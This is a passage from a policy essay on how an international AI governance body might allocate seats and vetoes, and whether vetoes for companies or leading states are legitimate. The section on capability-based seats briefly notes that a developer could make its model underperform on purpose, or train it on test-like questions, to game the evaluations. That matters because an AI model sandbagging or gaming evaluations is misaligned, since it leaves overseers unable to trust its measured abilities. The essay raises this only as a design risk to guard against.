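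The more serious objection is that allocating votes by computing power would reward members for preparing the large training runs the body is meant to restrain. A developer that complied with a limit and bought fewer chips would lose votes to one that ignored it. Computing power therefore seems better suited to deciding who must join than how many votes each member gets. The membership threshold would still need regular revision.

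### Seats that follow capability

Measured capability is closer to what an AI body cares about, but it is easier to manipulate. A developer could train its model on questions like those in the test, or release a model just before the review. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could deliberately make its model score badly. Rankings also depend on the choice of test. Moonshot dropped in the rankings when Artificial Analysis changed its index.

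Giving everyone who qualifies an equal vote would reduce the temptation to chase higher scores. If the top five developers each get a seat and one vote, the leader gains nothing by scoring higher. Only companies near the cutoff have a reason to cheat, so evaluators can concentrate on them. Allocating votes in proportion to scores would instead reward every extra point, including points for dangerous abilities.

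Averaging scores over several years also helps, because one lucky release or one delayed launch would no longer decide who sits on the body. Suppose a newcomer scores 40 points for two years and then 70, while an established developer scores 55 every year. The newcomer overtakes immediately on yearly scores. On a three-year average, it has only 50 points after its first good year and 60 after its second, so it takes the seat a year later. The drawback is that the new leader spends that year without a seat, which is a long time in AI. An AI body might instead average over a single year and let a developer keep its seat until it has fallen outside the top five at two reviews in a row.

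Whoever runs the tests should not benefit from the results. The ILO's impartial committee is a reasonable model, but its findings take effect only after the governing body makes a decision. In an AI body, independent evaluators could publish a new list each year that would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the members rejected it. A member with 16% of the votes can block a change at the IMF, but under this rule it would have to persuade most of the other members to reject the list. Members could still reject a list if the evaluators made an obvious mistake.

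### End dates and triggers

An end date avoids the need to measure anything. The European Union used one to phase out an old system of voting weights. The Treaty of Nice had given each government a negotiated number of votes in the Council of Ministers. Poland got 27 and Germany 29, although Poland had less than half as many people. The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these weights with a rule under which most decisions need 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Poland stood to lose influence and resisted until 2007, when it accepted the change in return for a delay. The old weights stayed in use until 2014, and any government could still ask for them until March 2017. They ended on schedule, and the population figures are now updated every year without a new negotiation.

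The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how an end date can fail. It recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states, because they had tested a bomb before 1967, and forbids its other members to acquire one. It took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Most of them had good reason to, since they did not want their neighbors to get the bomb, but they could not extend the treaty without also extending the special status of the five.

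The two cases differed mainly in what would happen without a new decision. In the EU, the old voting weights ended unless governments changed the treaty again. Under the nuclear treaty, the privilege could lapse only if the rest of the treaty lapsed too. An AI charter should therefore put the end date on the seat or veto alone and keep the rest of the agreement in force. Forethought's interim treaty for an AGI project puts the deadline on the whole arrangement, so members could have to choose between continued American control and no agreement.

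A trigger ends a role when a specified event happens, rather than on a set date. Thomas's membership trigger might never be reached. Better triggers for a company's seat might be two years without a model near the frontier, a change of owner, or the loss of most of its staff, as happened at Inflection. Any trigger should depend on facts that the holder can't easily control, and it works best with an end date in case it is never reached.

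### Narrowing the veto

A veto that covers few subjects does less harm if the wrong party holds it. Intelsat's interim agreements listed 14 important decisions that needed votes in addition to the American share, and left the rest to a simple majority. In an AI body, a leading developer might have a veto over disclosing its model's weights to other members, and a leading state might have one over inspections of military sites. Neither would need a veto over test standards or the budget.

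But somebody has to decide which subjects are on the list. Procedural questions are exempt from the Security Council veto, but in 1945 the great powers declared that they could veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. In 1948 the Soviet Union used this "double veto" to stop the Council from investigating the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. It first blocked the attempt to treat the proposed investigation as procedural, then vetoed the proposal. A restricted veto in an AI body would need an arbiter, such as a panel of arbitrators, whose rulings the veto holder could not block.

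Holders should also have no veto over a review of their own role. Under Article 109 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the Charter, so the five permanent members cannot prevent one. But any change the conference recommends needs ratification by all five. The Assembly agreed in principle in 1955 to hold such a conference but has never done so, which is unsurprising when any permanent member could block the results.

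For the rule to work, holders must also be unable to block the outcome. All of them should abstain from a vote on any reserved seat, because if each abstained only on its own, they could protect one another. If three developers have reserved seats on a body of nine, four of the other six members should be able to end any of those seats. The holders would still need some protection from a sudden shift in opinion, and requiring two votes a year apart would provide it without giving them a veto.

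### What a removable role is worth

Each of these devices makes a guaranteed role less attractive to the company or state it is meant to bring in. The developer in the earlier example values staying out at 10 units a year and ordinary membership at 8, with a veto adding 3. Over ten years, staying out is worth 100. If the developer cannot leave once it has joined, membership with a six-year veto is worth only 98. With a seven-year veto it is worth 101, so the developer joins.

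A veto that the other members might remove has to be stronger to have the same expected effect. To add 20 units over ten years, a veto certain to last needs to add 2 units a year, while one with a one-in-five chance of being lost each year after the first needs to add about 4.5. The founders can offer a narrow veto that lasts or a broad one that might not last. The narrow one is usually safer for the other members, because a broad veto could do a lot of damage in the first few years, when members are deciding the basic rules.

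If the developer can leave, even a one-year veto is enough to make it join, but it will leave when the veto expires if ordinary membership is still worth less to it than staying out. A short veto works only if leaving has become less attractive by then, for instance because large markets have started to require the body's approval or because members share chips and test results. The founders would have to create those advantages while the developer still had its veto and might want to block them.

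How much an end date reduces a role's value also depends on why the holder wants the role. The United States could accept a smaller share of Intelsat because the decisions it cared about came early. Similarly, a veto lasting two or three years may satisfy a developer that mainly wants to shape the first safety tests. But a leader that expects to be overtaken wants protection after it loses its lead, which an early end date would remove. It might accept a narrower but lasting guarantee, such as a right to equal treatment under the rules or to appeal to independent arbitrators, which would protect it without letting it stop the body from acting.

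## Is it legitimate to give companies or leading states a veto?

Even a narrow, temporary veto gives its holder a power other members lack, so the founders need to justify it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. The objections to guaranteed roles are mainly normative, though an AI body that most people thought illegitimate would also have trouble getting them to follow its rules.

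### The case against

The premises of the argument from political equality are that people subject to a decision should have an equal say in it, directly or through representatives, and that a veto gives its holder more say than anyone else. If both are true, nobody should have a veto over rules that affect nearly everyone. Erman and Furendal apply this standard to AI in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They criticize the habit of judging proposals only by their results, because it overlooks who chose the goals.

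Forethought's proposed AGI project would depart far from equality. Its nine founding countries contain about 9% of the world's people but would start with 67% of the equity. The project would set aside 5% of the equity for countries in good standing in proportion to population, and another 5% in equal shares per country. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the project's total equity from these two pools. The United States, with less than a quarter of India's population, would hold 52%.

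The premise that everyone should have an equal say is most convincing when everyone has about as much at stake. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that the political philosopher Thomas Christiano would have to call international law illegitimate if votes on it were equal but stakes were not. Unequal stakes could therefore justify unequal votes, but the extra votes wouldn't necessarily go to the leaders in AI. A safety rule might cost a developer billions of dollars, but other people might die without it.

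Companies face an additional objection, which is that anyone who makes binding rules for the public needs authority from the public. A company has none, because its executives answer to shareholders. It lacks what Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, call a "chain of legitimacy". Citizens elect a parliament, which can delegate tasks to an agency, which can delegate some of them further. The European Union's AI Act is connected to voters in this way, however indirectly, while Microsoft's internal AI principles are not, even though they may be just as sensible and more influential.

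A company can't make up for a lack of democratic approval by behaving well. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which anyone can read but no democratic body has approved. Wider participation is possible, since Anthropic has experimented with letting about 1,000 Americans help write a model's principles. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) accepts that good corporate procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but concludes that public authority also requires binding law and ways for the public to contest the rules.

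States can give a private organization a mandate. Under the Geneva Conventions, the International Committee of the Red Cross monitors how states apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal note that such mandates typically go to organizations with a moral mission rather than to companies. Still, Congress could delegate the drafting of AI rules to a body with company seats, as Thomas proposes. A veto would be harder to justify this way, because a company that could block the government's own rules would be overruling the source of its authority.

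The remaining objection, to companies and states alike, is that an ability to do harm gives nobody a moral claim to govern, yet founders offer guaranteed roles to whoever could do most harm by staying out. The offer may also encourage others to become dangerous enough to receive one, and a developer or state that kept pulling ahead could return to demand more. The usual warning is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In *Indecent Compromise; Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) recalls that Churchill compared it to a robber who demands one pound at gunpoint, demands two after getting the first, and finally settles for slightly less than two and some promises.

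The legitimacy of a veto depends partly on whether a company or state holding out for one is threatening anyone. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) defines coercion as a threat that leaves the other side with only options much worse than the status quo. A developer that stays out of a voluntary body and sells safe products coerces nobody, but one that plans to release a model it knows to be dangerous comes much closer, even without an explicit threat. Margalit thought that merely having nuclear weapons could be coercive.

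### Is an unequal body better than none?

Buchanan and Keohane argue that global institutions can be legitimate without giving everyone an equal say, because there is no worldwide political community in which everyone could have one, and many governments don't represent their own citizens. They also set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. They reason that people disagree about what justice requires and that progress toward it needs working institutions, so refusing to support any institution that isn't fully just would be self-defeating.

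They propose three main criteria for legitimacy. An institution is minimally acceptable morally if it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. It offers a comparative benefit if it provides something people could not otherwise get. That benefit counts for less if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. An institution has integrity if its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals. Its claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of these criteria and meets them more fully.

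An AI body with an American and a Chinese veto could be legitimate if it prevented a dangerous race, respected basic rights and did what it promised, and if neither country would join on equal terms. Other countries would then have good reason to support it. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than outside it.

But the criteria count against some vetoes. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its goals. Their example is the UN Security Council, whose decision-making may leave it unable to stop large-scale human rights violations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar flaw. It is meant to prevent secret AI projects, but it lets the United States and China block inspections of their own territory.

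A veto over amendments also fits badly with their demand that people be able to challenge whom an institution answers to. They note that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. They want institutions to justify controversial policies in public and release enough information for outside critics to check those justifications. They say members must also be able to change the terms of accountability in response to such criticism. A state that can veto any amendment can block changes to those terms for as long as they suit it.

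Another weakness of the comparison with feasible alternatives is that the veto holder partly decides what is feasible. An equal body may be infeasible only because the United States or China would refuse to join. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) discusses this kind of reasoning using the example of a kidnapper, who argues that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend could reasonably give the parents the same advice, but the kidnapper can't use it as a justification, because the kidnapper is the reason they have to pay.

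Smaller countries may be right to accept an American veto even if the United States is wrong to demand one. The United States would have a better argument if it had a reasonable fear, for example that other members would use inspections to steal its technology, because it would then be asking for protection rather than a reward.

### When is a compromise rotten?

Margalit thinks political compromises are generally good, and that even shabby ones can be worth making for the sake of peace. But he thinks nobody should make a rotten compromise, whatever it would achieve. A rotten compromise is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation.

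Margalit considers the Munich agreement rotten because of who signed it, and the US Constitution rotten because its terms accepted slavery to bring the southern states into the union. The Constitution protected the import of enslaved people until 1808 and required the return of those who escaped. Margalit holds a society responsible for the options available at the time, and abolition was already one of them.

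By this standard, a veto for a leading state or developer would usually be shabby at worst. An AI agreement could be rotten if it helped a government subject people to cruelty and humiliation. Under Forethought's proposal, any country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI. Some of those countries would have brutal governments, so the restrictions would need to rule out uses such as tracking down dissidents.

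A bad bargain is also harder to excuse as unavoidable if negotiators had another live option. If they had seriously considered a body with a narrower veto, they couldn't defend a broad one by comparing it only with no agreement. Margalit observes that some disputes become easier when the parties describe them differently, as when two sides that claim sovereignty over a holy site agree to discuss its use instead. Similarly, a developer that asks for a veto may really want to keep its methods secret, which a confidentiality rule could achieve.

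### Vetoes as protection

Defenders also argue that vetoes protect minorities. A country that expects to lose every vote has reason to want a veto over the decisions that would hurt it most. By this reasoning, though, vetoes should go to the members with the most to fear from a majority, and leading states and companies are usually among the best protected already. China is a harder case because it is very powerful but could be permanently outvoted in a body full of American allies.

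A veto can also restrain the strongest member. Forethought's main proposal would let the smaller founders block major decisions if they act together, partly to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. That risk is a good argument for giving them blocking power, but it does not support the American veto in the same plan.

These replies work less well for companies. A government can regulate a developer without its consent, so there is usually an alternative to giving the company a veto. But a company has legitimate interests that a hostile majority could damage, including its property and trade secrets. Courts and independent appeals can protect those interests without letting the company decide the rules for everyone else.

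Some leading states, like companies, lack a public mandate. China's government does not derive its authority from free elections, and Buchanan and Keohane deny that an illegitimate state can make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. The case for a Chinese veto therefore rests on what the body could achieve with China in it. A company could make the same argument, but it would have to show that no government was able to regulate it.

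Companies can contribute to AI governance without a veto. Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", who decide on behalf of others, from "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. A developer with only an advisory seat could be an agent of democracy by publishing its test results or giving evidence to regulators.

### Binding people who had no part in the deal

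Countries can refuse to sign an AI treaty, but they may have little real choice if joining is the only way to get advanced chips. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak democracies have similarly little choice about joining the World Trade Organization. They conclude that even the consent of democratic states is not enough to make an institution legitimate.

Some people have no chance to consent to agreements that affect them. Czechoslovakia was the victim of the Munich agreement but not a party to it, and nobody asked enslaved people whether they accepted the American founding bargain. An AI treaty would also affect people whose governments never joined, people whose governments don't represent them, and people who aren't yet born.

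Buchanan and Keohane's approach suggests that the founders' consent can't bind people who never agreed, but that the institution's conduct can give those people reasons to respect its rules. They might have good reason not to undermine a limit on AI training, for example, if it prevented a catastrophe, violated no basic rights and remained open to challenge. Those reasons would weaken if the institution stopped working or if its founders refused to consider changing it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues does poorly by this standard, because members outside its Executive Council can't vote on amendments that would bind them.

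### Who was in the room in 2026

In June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, met with AI executives in Évian, France. A few weeks later, the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) described the Évian meeting as a conversation between "the powerful and the more powerful".

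Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argued that companies should have a say in the process but not control it. They proposed an international AI agency that a coalition of willing states could start, so that the United States and China could not block it. Their plan avoids giving leading states a veto, but most countries might also be absent at the start.

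An equal seat can also give a country very little power. In Geneva, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power rather than "a performative seat at the table". She began by conceding that the UN is always the sum of its members (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

In the United States, Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials were making the main decisions in closed meetings without the public, and that nobody had elected OpenAI's Sam Altman to decide which risks were worth taking. Austin cited polls showing that 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The polls are good evidence that Americans want stricter rules, but they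 don't measure who Americans think should vote on those rules.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted the planned American regulator to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organizations, largely for practical reasons. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to trust certificates from an American body funded by industry, and American companies need foreign buyers to trust those certificates. A few such seats would depart from equality much less than a veto would. But voters don't elect public-interest organizations either, so the objection about authority applies to them unless a legislature or another accountable body chooses them.

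Participation figures give some support to the complaint about excluded countries. A 2024 UN report examined seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries were party to none of them, while only seven, all from the developed world, were party to all, according to UN Geneva (2025). The figure of seven is weaker evidence, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement open only to the G7's seven members, but the 118 countries make up 61% of the UN's membership. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a separate survey of 40 countries, of which only six had signed all five major declarations on AI safety.

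The UN's new Dialogue is open to every member, so fewer countries are now completely absent from international talks on AI governance. But countries may still be absent from the places where the important decisions are made. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found AI governance to be largely voluntary and concentrated in companies.

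Forethought calls the founding group in its own plan "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and rates the plan as less legitimate than a UN-led project. It defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to avoid one country making all the decisions. Buchanan and Keohane's criteria could support that defense, but only while a more representative project was infeasible. The founders would then have a continuing duty to widen the membership as this became possible, and the United States would have to be willing to lose its majority.

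### Terms each side could accept

Someone who starts from political equality could accept a guaranteed role as a temporary exception, but only if representatives of the people it affected approved it and members without such a role could end it. Valenzuela's view that democracy stays incomplete while reserved domains last also supports requiring a way to end the role. Critics who object to rewarding power would also want the company or state to give up something substantial, such as secrecy about its largest training runs, and to have no right to renegotiate whenever it grew stronger.

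A defender who follows Buchanan and Keohane could accept a longer guarantee if the holder would otherwise stay out and no feasible body would do significantly better. The defender would still have to oppose a veto that let its holder escape inspection or block every reform. Both sides could therefore accept giving a leading state a temporary veto over matters such as the release of its military secrets.

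The defender and the critic could agree to give companies advisory seats, or a minority of the votes in a body that a legislature had created and could overrule, though the critic would also want safeguards against capture. They would still disagree about legitimacy if a company's veto were the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The defender could regard the resulting body as legitimate until an alternative became available. The critic might also agree to the veto, but as a ransom that gave the company no right to rule.
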